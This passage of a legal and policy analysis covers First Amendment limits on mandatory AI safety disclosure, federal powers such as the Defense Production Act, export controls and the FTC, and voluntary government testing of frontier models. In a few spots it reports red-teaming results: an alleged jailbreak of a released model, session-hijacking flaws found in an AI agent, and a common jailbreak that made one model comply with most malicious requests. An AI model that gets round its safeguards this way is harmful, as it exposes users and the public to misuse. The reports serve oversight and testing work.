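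These rulings matter for a federal AI law because developers could challenge it in Washington, D.C., as well as in California. A system card released with a new model is somewhat like a product label, but a quarterly report on models that only the company's staff use is not.

### California's reporting laws

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has heard most of the cases closest to AI safety disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a California law that required large social media companies to send the state attorney general reports twice a year for publication. The companies had to state whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they acted on such content. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked these requirements because they made companies take positions on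 "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court suggested a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting requirements.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that required businesses to assess the risks to children before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, and to plan how to reduce those risks. Businesses had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request, and the law kept it confidential. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and act on them. But the court indicated that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might be acceptable.

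The most important recent ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which business groups challenged two California climate laws. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed one kind of disclosure and found two others likely unconstitutional:

| What companies had to disclose | Test | Preliminary ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy (SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2) | Intermediate | Likely constitutional |
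| Greenhouse gases from suppliers, customers and other outside parties (SB 253, Scope 3) | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| The financial risks they face from climate change, and what they are doing about them (SB 261) | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reporting as commercial speech because it consisted of facts about a company's own operations that mattered to investors. The court compared the emissions figures to product warnings and noted that the law did not require companies to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. It also credited studies showing that similar requirements had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

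SB 261, by contrast, would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court regarded these disclosures as subjective opinion on a politically contested subject. It also held that California had less restrictive ways to pursue its aims, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

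A district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement, although National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that the statute expressly provides for this. Any request for a rehearing was due by November 23, and there is no public sign of one so far. The ruling is preliminary, so both sides can still present more evidence.

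### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

*xAI v. Bonta* is the only case of this kind that directly concerns AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough.

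The speech claim was closer. Judge Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because it gives the public information "necessary to determine whether they will use" xAI's model instead of another (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). xAI argued that the law was really meant to root out bias, but the judge found nothing in the text requiring companies to discuss bias. He suggested that the disclosures might be factual and uncontroversial, but declined to apply *Zauderer* because the case was so far from misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he thought it was too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

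xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure. The drug-price ruling is Judge Lucy Koh's opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring manufacturers to report and explain large price increases. As of November 28, the panel had not published a decision, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

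Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could nullify AI transparency laws well beyond AB 2013. The danger is real because if courts apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to publish a plain summary of training data, almost any safety reporting requirement would be hard to defend. A ruling for California would settle less. It would support requirements to disclose facts about a model, but safety laws often also require companies to judge how dangerous their models are, which AB 2013 does not.

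### Is a compulsory report commercial speech?

Opponents of disclosure laws argue that a report written only because the government requires it is not commercial speech. Courts often ask whether a statement takes the form of an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-oriented legal group that opposed the climate laws, argued that the reports those laws require meet none of these criteria. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part in *Sanchez*, would have blocked SB 253 entirely, reasoning that information about emissions does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

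Judge Bennett's objection is reasonable, because investors might want to know almost anything about a company. It is weaker for AI models on sale, where the information concerns the product itself. The foundation's argument is also too broad. No company has an economic motive to print a warning that hurts sales, so mandatory warnings could fail that part of the test.

Supporters of disclosure start from the audience's interests. Robert Post of Yale Law School has long argued that the law protects commercial speech so that the public gets information, which means that compelling more factual information usually serves the same purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute takes a similar view and, though it is devoted to free speech, supports the state on AB 2013. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* says governments should have "substantial leeway"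 to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

Judges and scholars also disagree about what makes a disclosure controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance requiring cell phone retailers to warn customers about radiation, because the warning did not make them take sides in a heated political dispute. But in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the same court struck down a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because regulators disagreed about whether the chemical causes cancer. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority had relied on *NIFLA*, a case about abortion, to decide one about product safety. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports a strong right to refuse compelled speech. In *The Right Not to Speak* (2026), he argues that state laws requiring social media platforms to warn users about the platforms'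 supposed dangers probably violate the First Amendment because the warnings are subjective.

The glyphosate approach is a serious problem for AI safety laws. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the president has dismissed the idea. If any scientific or political dispute over a risk makes disclosure controversial, companies would be freest to stay silent about the dangers that experts understand least. A better rule would treat a disclosure as controversial only if the specific statement is in dispute. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe can still agree that a model answered 40 of 100 test questions correctly.

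### Four disclosure duties compared

The bills before Congress combine several kinds of disclosure, and a court might uphold one and strike down another in the same law. The assessments below assume that the developer sells access to the model.

| Duty | Likely test | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a benchmark result | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Likely to survive |
| Publish a risk plan of the company's own design | Intermediate or strict | Uncertain |
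| State an opinion on catastrophic risk | Strict | Likely to fail |
| Give test results to an agency in confidence | Unsettled | Safest |

A benchmark result is a fact about the company's own product, like an emissions figure or the origin of a cut of meat, and customers can use it to compare models. A developer that considers the benchmark a poor measure of danger would not have to endorse it and could state its objection in the same document. The legal risk increases if the law also requires the company to state a judgment based on the score. A mandatory label such as "high-risk model" for products that exceed a certain score would look much more like the conflict-minerals phrase.

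A requirement to disclose a risk plan is harder to defend. *X Corp.* suggests that the government can require a company to disclose policies it already has, and a frontier AI framework describes what the company does with its own models. In a 2023 case about share buybacks, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, treated a company's reasons for its own decisions as factual. But SB 261 also required companies to disclose how they were reducing a risk, and the Ninth Circuit found the whole law likely unconstitutional. A framework must also explain how a developer decides that a risk is too high, which is partly a value judgment.

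Letting developers design their own safety plans gives a disclosure law only limited protection from a First Amendment challenge. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk and lets them choose that approach. But the social media law in *X Corp.* also let companies set their own policies, or say that they had no definition of hate speech, and the court still ruled against it. A law has a reasonable chance of surviving if it requires developers to describe testing procedures and security measures, but a poor chance if it requires them to discuss how much danger society should accept.

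A duty to state an opinion on catastrophic risk is the weakest of the four. To say whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths, a developer must predict how people will use it and what safeguards will fail. SB 261 and the assessments in *NetChoice* required similar predictions. The government's best reply is that neither case involved weapons or mass casualties. In *NetChoice*, the harm was children's exposure to lawful content, so the assessments threatened other people's speech. A court might accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and still strike the duty down, because the government could test the model itself or restrict dangerous models directly.

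Disclosure is politically milder than licensing, but this last argument implies that a rule against releasing a dangerous model may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a rule that makes the company describe the danger, at least if judges treat the release as conduct. A developer would probably reply that software, or the text a model produces, is itself protected speech.

Confidential reports raise a different legal problem because customers never see them. They do not inform purchases, so the usual reason for calling a disclosure commercial speech does not apply. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that confidentiality makes the First Amendment irrelevant. It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities tell the attorney general the names of their major donors.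 But *Bonta* was about freedom of association, and the donors had reason to fear harassment if their names leaked, whereas a model's test scores reveal nothing about anyone's beliefs.

The D.C. Circuit has been more willing to distinguish private reports from public statements. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court rejected the claim and stressed that the agency was the report's only audience. This is the better view for factual reports, because tax returns, accident reports and safety filings would be suspect if every demand for information had to pass strict scrutiny. A confidential report also does not force the company to deliver a message to its customers, the main injury in most compelled-speech cases.

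A duty to give an agency factual test results in confidence is therefore the safest of the four. The company doesn't have to state an opinion or publish anything, and the government has an obvious need for the results. But the duty is safe mostly because the results are factual. An agency that demanded a confidential opinion on whether a model endangers civilization would face much the same objection as in *NetChoice*.

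### How to lower the legal risk

Sokhansanj and Arnold, both of the Institute for Law & AI, advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect each disclosure to an AI product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The FRONTIER Act could follow this advice with small changes. Its launch reports must include the "results" of each catastrophic-risk assessment, a word that could cover both a test score and the company's conclusion about what the score means. The bill could instead list specific items, such as the tests the company ran, the methods, the scores, the outside testers and the safeguards in place at release, and make the company's own interpretation optional.

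Somebody still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the bill already gives much of that work to licensed auditors, who choose to take the job. But it makes the developer publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, including criticism the developer may disagree with. Having the Under Secretary publish these documents instead would avoid most of the First Amendment problem. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court noted that a state could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file.

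H.R. 8094, the FTC transparency bill, needs more care because it asks developers to describe their precautions for 12 kinds of sensitive question, and *X Corp.* shows the danger of making companies report on content categories chosen by the government. Requiring disclosure about weapons and cyberattacks is legally much safer than requiring it about hate speech or misinformation. If Congress adds categories, it should avoid those that invite a company to take sides on lawful opinions.

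Congress should also collect evidence before it passes a law. In *Sanchez*, studies showing that disclosure reduced emissions helped California, but the court found that the record did not support the state's claim that it was preventing misleading speech. A developer could argue that voluntary reports or government testing would achieve the same aims with less compulsion. Congress could answer by citing the gaps in voluntary reporting that the Foundation Model Transparency Index found. Showing how customers, insurers or officials would use the results would also help, because evidence that developers do not disclose something does not prove that disclosing it would reduce any danger.

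Congress should put each duty in its own provision and state that the others remain in force if a court strikes one down. The duties to test a model, protect its weights and follow a safety plan mainly regulate conduct, so they should not depend on the duty to publish. A company that won the right to keep its plan private would then still have to follow it.

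## What the executive branch can demand under existing statutes

The executive branch can already demand some confidential reports of test results, the kind of disclosure least exposed to a First Amendment challenge. It relies on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is meant to prepare industry for war, export control law to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and the Federal Trade Commission Act to regulate business practices. Administrations of both parties have used these laws on AI developers since 2023.

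### The survey power in the Defense Production Act

Presidents mostly use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get things made. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives examples ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries. Section 705 of the act also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He can "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to administer or enforce the act.

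In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studies of how well US industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these studies as industrial base surveys, which companies must answer. Officials must first define an inquiry's scope and purpose and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Section 705 applies to "any person," so it covers developers regardless of whether they have a government contract, how much revenue they earn or how much computing they use. Officials can demand sworn testimony and documents, including records of safety tests, and can inspect premises and property. The government might argue that a model is property it can inspect, but running tests on a model goes well beyond looking at it.

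A person who willfully refuses to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so most of the pressure to comply comes from the prison term and the threat of contempt of court. If the company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Officials can therefore use Section 705 to learn about a model, but the information will rarely reach customers or researchers.

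### Executive Order 14110 and the first reports

President Biden used this power in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on an ongoing basis. They had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
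- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.

Until the government issued guidance on red-team tests, the order required test results on particular dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which California and the FRONTIER Act later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), the order would apply to future large models from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

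The White House began implementing the requirement in January 2024. Ben Buchanan, the president's AI adviser, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing results across companies. By September, major developers and computing providers had answered a first mandatory survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Their answers stayed confidential, and there is no public evidence of whether the survey changed any launch.

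That month the Commerce Department proposed to make the survey a regular requirement. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes a rule covering the development, training and testing of powerful models. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies above the thresholds would notify the department every quarter, and a company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this. Notifications would cover training under way and training planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions about safety tests and security, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

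The proposed schedule would have given officials early notice of a training run but not necessarily of a launch. A company could finish testing a model in May and release it the same month, but its next notification would not be due until after the quarter ended, and the test results might come a month later. To ensure disclosure before launch, the rule would have needed a deadline linked to release.

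The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but it could not change section 705, so Trump or a later president could order similar reports again without asking Congress.

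### Does a survey power cover quarterly reports?

Critics of the Biden order argued that a power to study industry does not extend to supervising it continuously. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, pointed out that the order responded largely to broad social harms, such as discrimination and job losses, yet relied on a Cold War defense law for the power to require reports. The law's text provides some support for the critics, since a study normally ends and the requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance fits a single investigation better than a duty with no end date.

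But the rest of section 705 suggests that the president can require recurring reports. The 2003 sentence says that the power "includes" industry studies, so it is not limited to them. Congress also let the president act by regulation and require people to keep records, and both are normal ways to create a lasting duty. A quarterly survey can have a defined scope and purpose just as a single survey can. The need for fresh data is also easy to explain, because the industry's leading models change several times a year.

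It is less clear what the reports may cover, because they must serve the administration of the DPA itself. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this connection to national defense in 2024, when it said the information would help ensure that AI models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. That reasoning is convincing for results on weapons and hacking, but it would be a poor justification for requiring reports on bias in hiring or the quality of medical advice.

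A rule limited to severe security risks therefore has a good chance of surviving a court challenge, even if it requires reports every quarter. The president's case would be much weaker if officials used the reports to decide which models could launch, because section 705 contains nothing about approving products and the major questions doctrine would weigh against reading that power into it. No developer appears to have challenged the 2024 survey in court, so no judge has ruled on these questions.

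### The act's expiry date

The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a government funding bill, moved the deadline from September 30. Trump signed the funding package in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extended.

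Congress usually renews the act, sometimes late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but the bill had no Senate companion as of August. Another short extension could come with the next funding bill. A temporary measure lasting into January or March 2027 is one of the likelier outcomes, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

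If the act lapsed, the status of section 705 would be unclear. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* provision lists the sections that survive, and section 705 is not among them. Yet section 705 gives the president the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." A court would try to give those words some meaning. It might let the government finish existing inquiries and compel reports already due, but be more skeptical of a new survey on a subject the act no longer governed.

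A military procurement statute could substitute for section 705 of the DPA. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* lets the President collect information needed to administer several chapters of defense law. Its wording is nearly the same as section 705's, and it does not expire with the DPA. No administration appears to have tried using it on AI developers. It would be better suited to questions about models the military might depend on than to questions about a consumer chatbot.

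### Export controls and the suspension of Anthropic's models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of goods, software and technology on national security grounds. It does not expire. Its definition of "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Commerce Department can impose a restriction by issuing a general rule or by notifying a single company by letter that it needs a license. In 2022 it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China.

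These powers apply to anyone who handles a controlled item. Exporters must keep records and produce them on request, and license applicants must describe the item, the recipient and the intended use. The act does not require anyone to publish a safety report. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so companies comply with demands before disputing them.

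In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that the company offered to few customers because of its hacking ability. That same week, on the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Read literally, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer that day, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

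Anthropic said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern." The company understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow technique, mainly asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that this was not enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new launches. Outsiders have only the company's description of the evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not immediately answer a request for comment.

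The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic made commitments. The models had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI at the time, so some critics suspected political motives. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the government needed the ability to block dangerous models in extraordinary situations, but that this decision had not followed a consistent, rules-based process.

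ABC News and MeriTalk describe the directive as an export control without naming a statute. The 2018 act is the most likely basis, since it covers foreign nationals inside the country and lets the Commerce Department act by letter. But it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the customer receives only answers while the weights stay on the company's computers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet is not an export of the underlying technology. The government could reply that a model's answers can transfer controlled technology, for instance when they explain how to build a weapon. That argument would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all use by foreigners.

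A developer could also raise a First Amendment claim. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company cannot have one set aside just for being arbitrary. It would have to show that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory power. Anthropic negotiated, and no court reviewed the directive.

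This weakness in court review helps explain how a power to restrict exports can produce disclosure. A company that loses sales every day has a strong reason to offer whatever would satisfy officials, including test results, details of its safeguards, and early access to the next model. Officials need no statute entitling them to the information, because the company's disclosure is formally voluntary. Other developers can see what happened to that company and may approach the government before their own launches. The president had signed an order on voluntary testing ten days before the directive, and the directive gave every developer a new reason to volunteer.

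Disclosure obtained this way is quick and may be better than nothing if a model is really dangerous, but it is a poor basis for regular oversight. Each company gets its own terms, the public may never see them, and officials can ask for concessions unrelated to safety. Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the letter arrived, so the power did not produce disclosure before that launch. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

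The Commerce Department could take a more regular approach and require a license for foreign access to any model above a threshold. Nearly every commercial model has foreign users, so this would come close to requiring a license for every launch. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is a partial precedent. It would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, along with chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A license requirement for online access would depend on the same doubtful definition of an export.

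### The Federal Trade Commission's information orders

The FTC has a power better suited to safety disclosure. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about their business, conduct and practices. This power covers most businesses that affect commerce, except banks and certain carriers. The FTC does not need to suspect that anyone has broken the law to issue an order.

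The FTC could order a developer to report what tests it ran before a launch, what the results were and who approved the release. It has already asked AI companies related questions. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking how they tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after deployment.

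Companies rarely defeat a well-drafted order by objecting that it is too vague, too burdensome or unrelated to the agency's work. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for special reports and said an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that companies are obeying the law. The FTC can also require recurring reports. In the 1970s it ordered hundreds of large manufacturers to file detailed annual figures for each line of business, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the program in 1978.

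That history is a closer precedent for a standing safety report than anything in export law. The word "special" might support an order requiring a report before each launch, though an annual schedule or a new order for each model would be legally safer. Federal paperwork rules require White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies. The FTC could avoid that step by sending orders to only the nine largest developers, which would cover most frontier AI development.

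The FTC can publish parts of what it receives if this serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It would probably publish a report on the industry's practices instead of each company's test results. The penalty for failing to file starts 30 days after a notice of default and is only several hundred dollars a day. To compel a company determined not to file, it would therefore need a court order, and the model could have been on sale for months by the time the FTC got one.

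### Deceptive safety claims

Under section 5 of the same statute, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC could bring a case against a company that announced that outside experts had found its model safe when those experts had found serious problems. It could also act against a developer that broke a published safety promise, as it has long done with broken privacy promises.

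In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some school customers cancel their contracts. The FTC could similarly scrutinize a frontier developer's claims about its safeguards. But it would have to show that the claims mattered to customers, and a person choosing a chatbot for homework may not care how it performed on a biological weapons test.

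The main limitation of section 5 is that it punishes misleading statements but generally not silence. A developer that publishes no test results makes no claim about them. But a system card that reported only the favorable results of a test could be deceptive because of what it omitted, so the FTC has some influence over the content of reports that companies choose to publish.

The FTC can compel individual companies to provide documents and testimony when it investigates possible violations. If a company refuses, a court decides whether it must comply. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not clear which power the agency is using. The FTC could learn a great deal from the investigation about how the companies test their models without requiring them to report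 on future models.

A settlement could create such a duty for one company. FTC orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, as Facebook's privacy orders did. Breaking an order also exposes the company to civil penalties, which the FTC usually cannot seek for a first deceptive claim. This is a slow way to build oversight because it reaches only companies the FTC has accused of wrongdoing.

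### Standing duties and single demands

| Power | Can it require regular reports? | Can it require them before launch? | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 | Probably, by regulation | Yes, if the regulation sets that deadline | The government |
| Export controls | Only through a general licensing rule | Possibly, for models with foreign users | The government |
| FTC section 6(b) | Yes, at least annually | Untested; a separate order for each launch is safer | The FTC; the public may see parts |
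| FTC ban on deception | Only from a company under an order | Only if the order says so | The FTC, and the public if it sues |

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the best existing basis for an ongoing duty to disclose before launch. The Commerce Department could revive its 2024 proposal, limit it to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require test results a fixed number of days before release. Section 705 would not let the department stop a launch, and the duty would last only as long as the DPA remained in force and the president supported the requirement. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is a reasonable second choice, particularly for annual reports, and does not depend on the DPA's renewal.

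The June directive and the FTC's current investigation are better understood as one-time demands. They can get more information from one company than a routine report would, because the company has something immediate to lose. But an official has to know which company to ask and when, and nobody in government may have heard of the dangerous model yet.

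## The federal AI safety body and voluntary testing before release

A small Commerce Department center tests AI systems with their developers' permission, and its staff are the officials most likely to see a dangerous model before its launch. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and generally doesn't regulate. The center has had three names in three years, and since June 2026 the security agencies have taken over part of its job.

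### From AISI to CAISI and CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, days after the president's executive order on AI. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and develop standards for transparent and reliable models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

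On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center would focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, such as hidden backdoors in foreign models, and would oppose foreign regulation the administration considered excessive. It kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

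The change in emphasis was still in place in March 2026, when NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas in a presentation: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them mentions telling the public how dangerous a model is.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). As a result, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The date of the change is unclear, but the new name was in use by October 12.

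The second renaming hardly changed the center's mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. A partner page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, still has the older wording, which differs only in using "AI" instead of "SI". The new name is misleading, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the center tests models that companies sell today.

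### A center without legal powers

The executive branch created the center without formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it. One commerce secretary set it up, the next changed its purpose with an announcement, and a later one could close it.

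The center cannot order a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or postpone a launch. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the frontier companies is legally required to listen to it. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The center had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

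Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, rather than NIST, has some power to compel disclosure. The bureau ran the mandatory survey of AI developers in 2024 under the Defense Production Act. A president could order such surveys again without a new statute, and the bureau could then collect the test results for NIST's evaluators to interpret.

### How voluntary testing works

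The institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute was to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute but then also named the AI Safety Institute. The government announced the agreements but does not appear to have published their full texts.

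In May 2026 the center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before deployment, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website.

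In a typical test, the company gives evaluators access to a version of the model that is nearly ready for release. The evaluators ask it technical questions, set it practical tasks such as breaking into a deliberately insecure program, and try to get around its safeguards. They report to the company, which decides whether to fix anything and when to launch. None of the published descriptions mentions a minimum testing period or a right to delay the release. A company could give access so late that evaluators have time for only a few tests.

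The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 shows how much can be learned from such tests. The two institutes compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic in three areas: cyberattacks, biology, and the development of software and AI. The American team gave the models 40 publicly available hacking challenges. O1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British team used a different set of 47 challenges. O1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, and the best comparison model solved 46%.

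O1 therefore did best on one set of hacking tasks but not on the other. Anyone who had seen only one set of results would have drawn a wrong or overconfident conclusion. The American team also tested how well the models could improve other AI systems, on a scale from 0% for no improvement to 100% for matching the best human result. O1 averaged 48%, and the best comparison model averaged 49%. The institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited and that their findings did not establish whether o1 was safe to release.

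The government had information before OpenAI released the full o1 model on December 5, 2024, but the public did not get it until the institutes published their report on December 18.

Private feedback can still make a product safer. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center's researchers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary testing is most likely to work in a case like this, where the company has every reason to cooperate and the fix is easy. The example is little evidence of what a company would do if the only fix were a three-month delay.

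The center can test open-weight models without an agreement because anyone can download them. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The finding is useful to buyers, but it came after release, when nobody could recall the weights.

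### The June 2 executive order

In 2026 the White House built a second testing system around the intelligence agencies. President Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21 but canceled the event. He said he did not want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS News reported. On June 2 he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

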